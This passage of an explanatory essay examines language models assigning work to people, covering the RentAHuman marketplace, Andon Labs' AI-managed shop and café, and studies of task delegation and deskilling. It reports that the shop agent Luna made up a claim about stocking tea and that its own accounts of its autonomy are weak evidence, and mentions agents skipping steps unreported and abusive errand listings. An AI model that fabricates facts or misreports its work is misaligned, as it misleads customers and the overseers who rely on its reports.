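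AI companies also seem to leave the major decisions about their own work to people. *rTaste* (2026), another study of research judgement, cites a METR assessment of agents inside four leading labs. Agents there write much of the code and support a growing number of experiments, but METR found no evidence that any of the four labs relied on them to set research agendas or decide budgets.

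## Language models that give people tasks

Software was assigning people work long before language models could. In 2015, Uber and Lyft drivers got each job from a program that matched them with passengers, and they had about 15 seconds to accept it. The program also tracked the requests each driver turned down and the ratings passengers gave. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), who interviewed some of these drivers for *Working with Machines*, called this arrangement algorithmic management. Many warehouses use a similar system. A handheld scanner shows the worker which item to take next and from which shelf, the worker scans the item to confirm it is the right one, and the next job appears.

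In 2019, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* that Amazon's warehouse system measured each worker's pace and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said that managers could override the system. It had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year.

Programs like these can assign only the few kinds of task that a programmer defined in advance, such as collecting passengers and dropping them off, and they fill in the names and addresses. They can't send the driver into a restaurant to find out whether it is quiet enough for a speech. A language model can write that instruction, explain what counts as quiet if the driver asks, and change the plan if the restaurant has closed down.

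The older software is more dependable than a language model, though, because a program written to issue a warning after the third late arrival does so every time. A model that managed a shop in San Francisco wrote a similar rule but did not retain it.

### How an agent gets an errand done

Suppose an agent is arranging the workshop for 60 people, and a hall's website gives its capacity as "50 to 70, depending on layout". The agent can't go and count the chairs. But it can use a marketplace for human workers much as it uses a search engine, by sending a request and waiting for the answer. It writes this brief:

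> Visit the hall before 4 p.m. on Thursday. Count the chairs that are safe to sit on, including any in the cupboard. Send the total and a photo from each corner of the room. Payment: €15.

The brief has to cover questions that a colleague would settle on the spot. If it didn't mention the cupboard, an honest worker might report 52 chairs and miss another eight inside it.

Four people apply, and the agent picks the one who lives nearest and has finished similar jobs. On Thursday the worker reports 60 chairs, but the photos show only 52. The other eight may be in the cupboard, so the agent asks for one more photo. Checking the work is the weakest step, because the agent sees only what the worker sends. A dishonest worker could send last year's photos, or the agent could be too cautious and refuse to pay someone who had done the job properly.

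Once the agent accepts the proof, it releases the €15, books the hall and then orders lunch. If the worker had found only 40 chairs, the agent would have had to choose between renting 20 more and looking for another hall.

The agent hiring a person doesn't by itself make this model-directed work, because the organiser chose to hold the workshop and still directs the overall process. But the brief would be the same if the agent had chosen to hold the workshop, so the person counting chairs couldn't tell who had made that choice.

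### RentAHuman's claims and its early use

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets customers hire people for errands of this kind. A customer describes the task, the place and the proof required, then picks a worker or lets an agent pick one. The site holds the payment until the customer approves the proof. Agents can connect through the site's API or through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. RentAHuman invites customers to "Give your AI a body" and advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries.

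At first there was very little work for people with profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every publicly visible listing on 20 February and found 303, although the homepage advertised 12,049. The higher figure is exactly the total number of places in the 303 listings, since one listing can ask for hundreds of people to do the same thing.

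Workers had sent in 50,953 applications, but customers had filled only 2.4% of places (295), which is about 173 applications for every place filled. At one point the paper describes the 295 as listings, but its breakdown shows that they are places.

Customers could close a listing without hiring anyone, so a listing marked "completed" didn't necessarily mean that anybody had done the job. Of the 37 listings with that status, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers also tried the site as a worker. They applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as the listing required and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

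These figures date from when the site was about two weeks old, so they are a poor guide to how many jobs people complete there now. They do show that a site can have many profiles but very little paid work.

### Who posts the jobs

It is hard to tell how often agents do the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar checked how each listing reached the site and found that 204 came through the ordinary web page and 99 (32.7%) through the API or MCP. Some of the 99 arrived in rapid bursts or reused the same template, which suggests automation. But people can also use the API, and agents can use the web page, so the route isn't enough to tell who wrote a listing. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted pieces of a larger task, as a coding agent might, but even there the researchers couldn't rule out that a person wrote the listings.

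The site's own labels are even less informative. In February, the site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 that arrived through the API or MCP.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later count of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled "human", 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and 31 were labelled "other". YeckehZaare warns that nobody can verify the labels from the public data. If the site still labels some agents' listings as human, the 87% is too high. However, RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also says that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, and he has little reason to understate agents' role because he sells a service for them.

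These counts don't measure how often a model decided that something needed doing. In October, for example, a person earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to test the site, came up with the idea and paid for it.

In Porto, someone earned €9 by walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing didn't include a reason. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic because the site is focusing on tasks anyone can do, though customers also ask for photography, security audits and software testing. Only about half of the jobs require someone to be physically present.

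### Errands with a hidden purpose

Mehta and Deshkumar studied the site mainly because they were worried about abuse. Two researchers independently judged whether each listing was a security concern, then sorted the ones that were into six categories. These were roughly account fraud, impersonation, information gathering, social media manipulation, getting around login checks and abuse of referral schemes. They agreed well on which listings were a concern, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they couldn't settle a disagreement, they counted the listing as harmless, so their total is probably too low.

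Seven simple rules for screening text would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2%), only one of them by mistake. The researchers wrote the rules after judging the same listings, so the rules would probably make more mistakes on new ones. But the result suggests the site could have caught many of the bad listings with little effort.

The median price was $25 per worker across all the listings except two obvious jokes, though the paper's abstract misleadingly gives this as the median for the abusive ones. Typical prices for abusive listings ranged from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 an hour for impersonation.

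In the clearest cases, people had planned the abuse themselves and used the site's programming tools to automate it. Mehta and Deshkumar found only suggestive evidence of agents hiring people in ways the agents' owners hadn't intended, and none of attackers hijacking an agent to post jobs. The site still makes it easy to hide a purpose from workers, because each worker sees only one task.

### A shop with a model as its manager

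Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is a test of whether a model can manage people for months. Andon Labs, a small company that studies how models run businesses, opened it in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude.

Andon Labs started with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven, mostly in the offices of AI companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay the company's staff to do physical jobs such as restocking. None of the machines made a meaningful profit.

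Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a shop and make a profit, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month, so the lease costs $270,000 if the rent stays the same. By signing it, the founders made a bigger financial decision than Luna could make with its budget.

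Luna then designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email. It also wrote the staff rules and, according to Moneywise, updated them after seeing an employee using a phone when the shop was quiet.

According to a company post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. By August it had hired three people. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but qualified this with "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

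Accounts differ on how much Luna decides without help. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. Its examples include ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. According to the post, Luna takes broken tools and strategic doubts to a "Board" of human overseers. Moneywise reports that the owners approve significant purchases, and an SFGate reporter who visited in September thought that people had to rubber-stamp every decision.

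Luna's own account is weak evidence, because it sometimes makes things up. In an interview with NBC, it explained why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea. The shop doesn't sell tea, and Luna corrected the claim by email a few minutes later.

The stock was odd from the start. In April, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times report, described two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Nothing had a price tag, and customers had to pick up a telephone and speak to Luna to buy anything. When the SFGate reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A clerk was at the counter but wasn't allowed to make the sale.

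### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring this person, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to lead to a formal warning, and any more to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

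*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) summarises the company's own post about the case, which involved other problems besides lateness. When the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended. Stan reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no contractual action.

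Andon Labs says the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. A language model works only with the text it is given, so a rule stored in a file has no effect until the agent or the software around it looks it up. Replacing the model doesn't solve this. Reports in August named two different Claude models as the one behind Luna, and by December the shop's screen listed a third, Claude Fable 5.2. The handbook was also only advisory, like the plans that coding agents often depart from. A few lines of ordinary code could have counted the late arrivals and shown Luna the rule after the third one.

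Eventually, a staff member at Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. The staff member told Luna that the employee had already received warnings and prompted it further, and Luna then recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed the recommendation. Luna advised breaking the news in a conversation, and a person did so, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

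Luna made the recommendation, but people decided when to raise the matter, supplied the missing history and asked the question. Asking whether someone who keeps arriving late is "still a good fit" also hints at the answer. Without that conversation, the employee might have kept opening the shop late.

| Decision | Luna's part | Andon Labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a shop | None | Signed the lease, set the budget and the goal |
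| Stock, prices and hours | Chose them | Approved significant purchases |
| Hiring | Interviewed and selected people | Became their legal employer and guaranteed their pay |
| Attendance rules | Wrote them, then lost track of them | Told Luna to look them up |
| Dismissal | Recommended a warning, then dismissal | Raised the matter, supplied the history, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

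Andon Labs said that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. It may be the first case involving a language model, but Amazon's software was generating dismissals years earlier. That software compared a number with a target and applied its rules without being reminded, whereas Luna had to weigh warnings, training and excuses.

The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He also worries that developers are training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals, which could make future AI managers harsher. The evidence from the shop so far suggests that Luna was too patient, although it comes from a single employee. However, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

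### Working for Luna

The remaining staff don't seem to feel that a machine is ordering them about. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled this employee, who had found the former colleague unreliable and worried more that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. The store lead had told a reporter in April, "We're not pushing sales", according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

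Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk who said it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. The AI, Luna, tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. The clerk sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back room, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. Still, the clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

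The clerks therefore have more say than you would expect from the organisation chart, because they can see the room and ignore an instruction that makes no sense there. Andon Labs guarantees their pay, so they can afford to do this, whereas a worker on RentAHuman who ignores an instruction may not be paid.

Staff at the company's café in Stockholm also have to correct their manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also tried to stop fresh tomatoes going to waste by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas began displaying Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

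The egg order, like the workshop's headcount, looked reasonable on paper, but the agent lacked a fact about the stove that any barista could see in the kitchen. If it had described its menu to the staff before ordering, somebody would probably have told it.

### The shop's losses and its critics

The shop has made sales but no profit. Luna spent about $13,000 in the first weeks, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By September its $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, SFGate reported. During the IEEE Spectrum interview, the clerk was an hour into a shift and had seen two customers, who took free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

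A photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's screen, which may be the remaining balance. If so, the shop lost about $34,000 in under three months, compared with $40,000 in the previous five months.

Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs, and suspects that the humans led Luna to the dismissal, but accepts that a publicity stunt can be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do. SFGate's reporter argued that the experiment can't produce proper results because the shop sells nothing people want and humans approve the decisions.

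The founders say they want to learn how models behave in situations that will become common, as Axel Backlund told ABC News in April (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026). They have also said they don't plan to open a chain of AI-run shops. But in September the company announced a product called Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents, so publicity for Luna is now also publicity for Pion.

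The company's description of itself makes the criticism harder to reject. *Andon Labs*, a page about the company on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". But in the company's best-known case, the dismissal of an employee, humans started the review, corrected the agent's information and approved the outcome. Involving humans was a sensible way to treat an employee, but it makes the case poor evidence that the organisation can run without humans.

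The company has been open about Luna's failures, which counts in its favour, but failures also attract publicity. Complete logs of the decisions that people made, changed or prompted would be better evidence. It would also help to compare Luna with a person given the same $100,000 and premises. If that person had also lost $40,000 by September, the premises would be a more likely cause of the loss than Luna.

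There are similar doubts about RentAHuman. Pérez Colomé calls its success symbolic for now, and the person with the sign in Budapest was advertising an arrangement that a human artist had set up. The site can still be useful to the people who post there, as an ordinary marketplace for odd jobs.

### Experiments that a model chooses and people carry out

Some of the best results from models that give people tasks have come from laboratories. *Robin* (2025) describes one such system, from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. People asked Robin to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin searched the scientific literature and proposed looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs to try.

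Scientists ran the tests and gave the data to Robin, which analysed the results and proposed a further experiment to find out why one of the drugs worked. The scientists carried out that experiment too. A second round of testing led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The tests used cells in a dish, so they don't show that ripasudil helps patients.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported a narrower experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, which the model used to propose the next changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

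In both projects, the model made planning decisions that a senior scientist would normally make, such as which experiment to do next. People still chose the disease or the procedure, built the system, supplied the equipment and decided whether an experiment was safe to run. They also gave the model a measurable result to work towards. Luna's goal, profit, was measurable too, but a shop's takings also depend on the weather, its location and the number of tourists, so it is much harder to learn from them which products to stop ordering.

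The scientists know more about their tasks than errand workers do. Someone testing a drug for macular degeneration knows the purpose of the test and has the training to recognise a bad test, so they can object before wasting a week on it. A worker who receives only a short brief can follow it exactly without knowing whether the task was worth doing.

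## Whether people or models assign work better

People might accept tasks from a model more readily if it assigned them well. In several experiments, software assigned work better than people did, but the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as good. The best-known of these experiments predate today's language models, so they are better evidence of how people behave than of what current AI can do.

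### A robot that shared out the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) built a miniature assembly line in a laboratory for *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. A participant, a robot and an experimenter acting as an assistant put together a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit and then build it, but the robot could only fetch.

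Each of the 24 participants tried three arrangements, in varying order. In one, they assigned every task. In another, they chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned every task. The robot always decided the order of the tasks. It used a scheduling algorithm, not a language model.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
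|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

Letting the robot assign all the work saved nearly six minutes, almost five of them in planning. Participants assigned the whole team's work only once, on paper, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

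Gombolay and colleagues found that most participants preferred the robot to make all the decisions, although the researchers had expected people to like sharing them best. One participant called planning for three "a headache", but another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot and pretended to draw up the schedule that the same algorithm had produced. Participants then cared much less about who assigned the tasks. Their ratings of the three arrangements differed clearly on two questions, compared with nine with the robot. Some of the enthusiasm for the robot may therefore have been surprise that it could plan.

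The preference also seems to depend on how busy people are. *Towards A Natural Language Interface for Flexible Multi-Agent Task Assignment* (Brawer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Karakikes and Nathanael in which the preference reversed when people had a light workload. Supervisors with time to spare may want to assign the work themselves, even if people building Lego against the clock are glad not to. The paper also cites evidence that supervisors can sometimes spot important parts of the best schedule that a computer would take a long time to find.

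Brawer and colleagues propose a system in which a language model would turn a person's instructions into rules for a solver, as in the LLMFP method. If the person asked why a particular worker hadn't got a task, the software would try assigning it to that worker and report which rules this broke. They had not yet tested the design with users.

### Why people hand over the wrong tasks

Sharing work well also means knowing which tasks to keep. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared people who could pass tasks to an AI with an AI that could pass tasks to people. The figures below come from their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019).

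In August 2018, 449 people recruited online each labelled 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each photograph and earning five cents per correct answer. Some of them could pass any photograph to an image classifier whose accuracy they knew, and its answer then counted as their own.

In the reverse arrangement, the classifier gave each possible label a score, which serves as an estimate of the chance that the label is right. It passed the photograph to a person if its highest score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

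| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI passed photographs to people | 87.0% |

The AI classifier scored ten points higher with help from people who were, on average, worse at the task. This was possible because the photographs that were difficult for people differed from those that were difficult for the classifier. Only three of the 146 people lowered the score below what the classifier achieved alone.

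People who could pass photographs to the AI gained just over two points, which may be due to chance. They tended to keep the easiest photographs. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label, they passed about 18% to the AI, however hard the photographs were.

Participants may have had no good strategy, or may not have wanted to rely on a machine. To find out, the team ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Advising people to hand the AI every photograph they rated below 4 raised accuracy by 1.9 points, though this too may be due to chance. When software handed those photographs over automatically, accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but was still no better than the AI's alone.

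Fügener and colleagues concluded that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know. But people's ratings of their own certainty were somewhat useful. Among people who chose for themselves what to pass on, the answers they kept were right 87% of the time when they felt certain and 43% when they felt most uncertain. About one in eight of the "certain" answers was still wrong, and a rule based on people's uncertainty can't catch those mistakes.

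The result for the AI that passed work to people has a weakness. The participants in that group labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers later picked out their answers to the hard ones that the AI would have passed on. People who received only hard cases from a machine might tire of them or resent them. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that reduces this doubt. They found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI passed them tasks, whether or not they knew the AI was doing so.

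### Newer tests with language models

Language models can also hand off the parts of a job they are unsure of, but the benefit varies. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI split each question into an average of almost nine smaller ones and passed 20% of these to people.

On FACTS, a set of factual questions that need several look-ups, the AI handed nearly half of the smaller questions to people. People alone got 45% right, the AI alone got 30%, and the combination beat both. On QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories, the AI handed over only 0.5% of the smaller questions, and the combination got 62.5% right, the same as the AI alone. The AI answered more than a third of the QuALITY questions wrong but was confident about nearly every part, so people had almost no chance to correct its mistakes.

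*MetaCogAgent* (2026) studied language-model agents that passed tasks to one another, with no people involved. The agents handed over 10.5% of easy tasks and 41.5% of hard ones, and 83.5% of the handovers went to an agent that did better than the original one. The agents were more discriminating than the people with the photographs, but they were choosing among a few other agents with fixed specialities.

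*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes people handing over a task when they believe the AI would do it better. That belief depends on their view of their own ability as well as the AI's, and knowing more about AI can only help them judge the AI's. An organiser may know exactly how well an agent compares halls and still overestimate their own ability to choose a good caterer.

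### How many agents one person can direct

If agents pass on only what they can't do, one person can look after many of them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023, revised May 2025) uses an economic model to work out the consequences. In the model, less knowledgeable workers do the routine jobs and pass the exceptions to a more knowledgeable "solver", who in an ordinary firm might be a manager or a senior expert.

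Let *z* be the share of jobs that a worker can finish alone, and *h* the amount of a solver's time that each request for help takes. If a solver supports *n* workers, and each of them attempts one job, the solver receives *n*(1 − *z*) requests. Answering them takes *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of the solver's time. A fully occupied solver has no time left over, so

*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1, and therefore *n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

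Suppose an events company has 200 agents, and each arranges one workshop a week. An agent can arrange 80% of its workshops alone, and each request for help takes a human director half a week, so *h* is 0.5. Ten agents send two requests a week, which is all one director has time for. If the agents improve to 90%, 20 of them send two requests a week.

The table assumes that the directors can solve 95% of workshops. The last column is *n*(0.95 − *z*), the number of workshops that succeed each week because an agent could ask a director.

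| Workshops an agent finishes alone | Agents per director | Directors for 200 agents | Workshops each director rescues per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 92% | 25 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 40 | 5 | 0 |

As the agents improve from 80% to 90%, the company can cut its directors from 20 to ten, but the agents still depend on people for everything they can't solve. It could make the same cut by halving *h*, for example by having agents write requests that a director can answer in a quarter of a week.

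The directors also contribute less as the agents improve. A director who stopped answering requests and arranged workshops personally would complete 0.95 a week, which is slightly less than they rescue when the agents are at 90% but more than they rescue at 92%. So directing stops being the best use of their time well before the agents know as much as the directors do. At 95%, the directors receive only requests that they can't solve either.

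Better agents don't always reduce the number of directors a company needs, because the company may run more agents. With 400 agents at 90%, it would need 20 directors again. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and agents can do. Their model predicts that people will move from routine work into solving problems when AI has about as much knowledge as ordinary workers. When AI has about as much knowledge as the people who used to answer the questions, some of those people move back to routine work.

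In a 2022 survey of lawyers working on mergers, automatic document review had let junior lawyers spend more time on clients and legal analysis. This fits the first prediction, although one survey can't show that the model is right.

### What it would take for AI to reach the top

In the model, an AI can answer questions for anyone who knows less than it does. If people can finish 80% of jobs alone and the AI can solve 85%, its answers can raise their success rate to 85%. Among people who can solve more than 85%, the most knowledgeable supervise AI workers.

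AI would remove the need for people at the top only if it could solve everything the most knowledgeable person can. Ide and Talamàs treat an AI that can solve every problem as a special case, and find that even the most knowledgeable people then lose income. They also consider a case where computing power exceeds the work available. There, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, but people who know more still handle the problems it can't solve.

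The results with the photographs suggest that the model has AI replace people at the top too soon. It ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, so a person could never help an AI that ranks above them. Yet the image classifier gained ten points with help from people who were worse on average. Even if the agents know more overall than an events director, the director may still be the only one who knows that people sign up their colleagues on a single row of the registration form.

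"Top" also has a narrow meaning in the model, since a solver answers questions but doesn't necessarily give orders. Ide and Talamàs consider an AI that can only give advice, perhaps because regulators forbid it to work alone. This AI can only be a solver, so it is at the top, although most people would call it an assistant. Total output is lower than with an AI that can also work alone, but the least knowledgeable people earn more because the AI helps them without competing for their jobs.

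### Leading agents and leading people

The best leaders of people might also be good at directing agents. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested this with 249 people. Each led groups of three followers through 12 puzzles, six with human followers and six with language-model agents. In one puzzle, the group had to work out why a machine was faulty. Every member had some clues that nobody else had, so the leader had to ask for them and combine them into an answer.

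Scores with people and with agents had a correlation of 0.81 after a correction for random error in the tests, and 0.67 before it. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. The scores were similar partly because a person who is good at logic puzzles will do well with any team. After the researchers allowed for such skills, the corrected correlation was still 0.69.

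Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but they didn't write more words. Leaders well above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those equally far below average. Leaders who judged their own performance accurately also tended to do better, though the link was weak and, for leaders of agents, could have been due to chance. Overconfident people were more willing to lead, whether the followers were people or agents.

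A cheerful tone was associated with better results from people but not from agents. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people may delegate more readily to an AI because they don't risk annoying a colleague. But some leaders in the puzzle experiment preferred strong human followers, who were better at filtering information and sometimes offered advice on solving the puzzle.

The puzzles were short and had correct answers. Nobody had to persuade a bored follower to stay or work out whether an agent had skipped a step without saying so. The study therefore supports hiring someone to direct agents if they ask good questions, but it can't show that a good manager of agents could run a human team for a year. It also doesn't test whether a model would lead people well.

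### Whether people will keep directing the work

Some researchers expect people to keep the most important decisions. In August 2026, Stanford's *How AI could uncover the hidden ways people work together* described work by Amir Goldberg, a professor of organisational behaviour, and Phanish Puranam. They argue that planning, budgeting and monitoring are mostly prediction, which AI does best. But they say that deciding which goals are worth pursuing draws on motivations that evolved to help people survive and that machines lack.

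Goldberg also expects people to resist handing over this responsibility even if AI becomes capable of it, and thinks managers may become more important. If people refuse to let AI set goals, it doesn't matter how good it is at setting them. The argument about motivation is less likely to hold up as models improve, since a model can already propose a goal and pursue it, as the agents that organised the event in San Francisco did. Stanford's article itself says that a machine's priorities come from its designers only "for now".

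Goldberg is also working on software that could take over more of the coordinating. Goldberg and Yankai Wang, a doctoral student, plan to train a model on calendars, emails and shared documents to predict the next event at work, as a language model predicts the next word. The project has no results yet, but the model might warn a team about a bottleneck or simulate a reorganisation before it happens.

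A second reason to expect people to stay in charge is that organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also think the gap METR's tests showed between AI's results on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

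This is a stronger argument for human direction in the near future than for permanent human direction. A company that takes five years to trust an agent with its budget still eventually hands it over. Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change. They want people to ask, for example, how clinical trials could become faster, since trials may hold back new drugs more than discovery does.

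The first argument against having people direct the work permanently is that they are slower and cost more. The robot planned the Lego assembly in 30 seconds, while people took more than five minutes. In *TasteVal*, a model's attempt at directing research cost a small fraction of an expert's. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that AI already works 10 to 100 times faster than people. A firm that waits for a person to make every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, even if the person's decisions are slightly better.

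*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that when an agent works alone for longer, people have fewer chances to step in, so their first instructions and final checks matter more.

Another argument for letting AI assign the work is that the classifier estimated its own accuracy well. On average, it put its chance of being right at 76.9%, and it was right 77% of the time. If current models could do this as reliably, they could decide which tasks to keep and which to give to people. But the AI that kept almost all of the questions about long stories was far too confident, and language models also misjudge how long their own work will take. Before letting an agent decide when to ask for help, a company could compare the agent's confidence with its results on a few hundred past jobs, and have people check a sample of the jobs where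 its confidence was high.

### Skill at assigning work and the right to choose its purpose

None of these experiments let the person or the AI choose the purpose of the work. Gombolay and colleagues wanted a Lego model built as quickly as possible, and Fügener and colleagues wanted correct labels. Ide and Talamàs say their model does not address where the work comes from.

Being better at assigning tasks doesn't give anyone the right to choose what the tasks are for. If an agent is better than the organiser at matching volunteers to jobs, the organiser has a good reason to let it draw up the rota. But that skill is irrelevant to whether teachers should give up a Saturday for the workshop. The teachers can claim a say in that because they would lose the Saturday, and so can whoever is paying the €3,000.

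Similarly, even if Luna became excellent at scheduling staff at Andon Market, the shop's founders would still have to decide whether profit should be its only goal.

Any method of assigning work needs a measure of success. The robot's algorithm tried to share the work evenly and finish quickly. One participant wanted to choose tasks because some were "more fun", even if the team took slightly longer. By that standard, the robot's faster schedule might have been worse. An organiser who asks an agent for the best rota should say whether "best" means the cheapest, the fairest or the one that volunteers will enjoy enough to come back next year.

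## What people may lose when a model plans for them

If an agent always draws up the volunteers' rota, the organiser gets no practice at it. After a year, the organiser may no longer notice a bad rota, or may have come to want whatever the agent ranks first. If most organisations work this way, people in general could lose influence over companies and governments. Randomised trials have tested the loss of skill, and researchers have searched real conversations for signs that people are giving up their own judgement. The claim that people could collectively lose control still rests mostly on argument.

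### The skills needed to check a model

People learn to plan partly by making mistakes. An organiser who once booked too small a hall will count the guests carefully next time. If an agent has always dealt with such problems, the organiser may not know that a headcount can go wrong, so won't think to check it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a version of this by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group did worse than about three-quarters of those who worked without the assistant. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although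 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The group with the assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them. Someone who supervises a coding agent needs to be able to find errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
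|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

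These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

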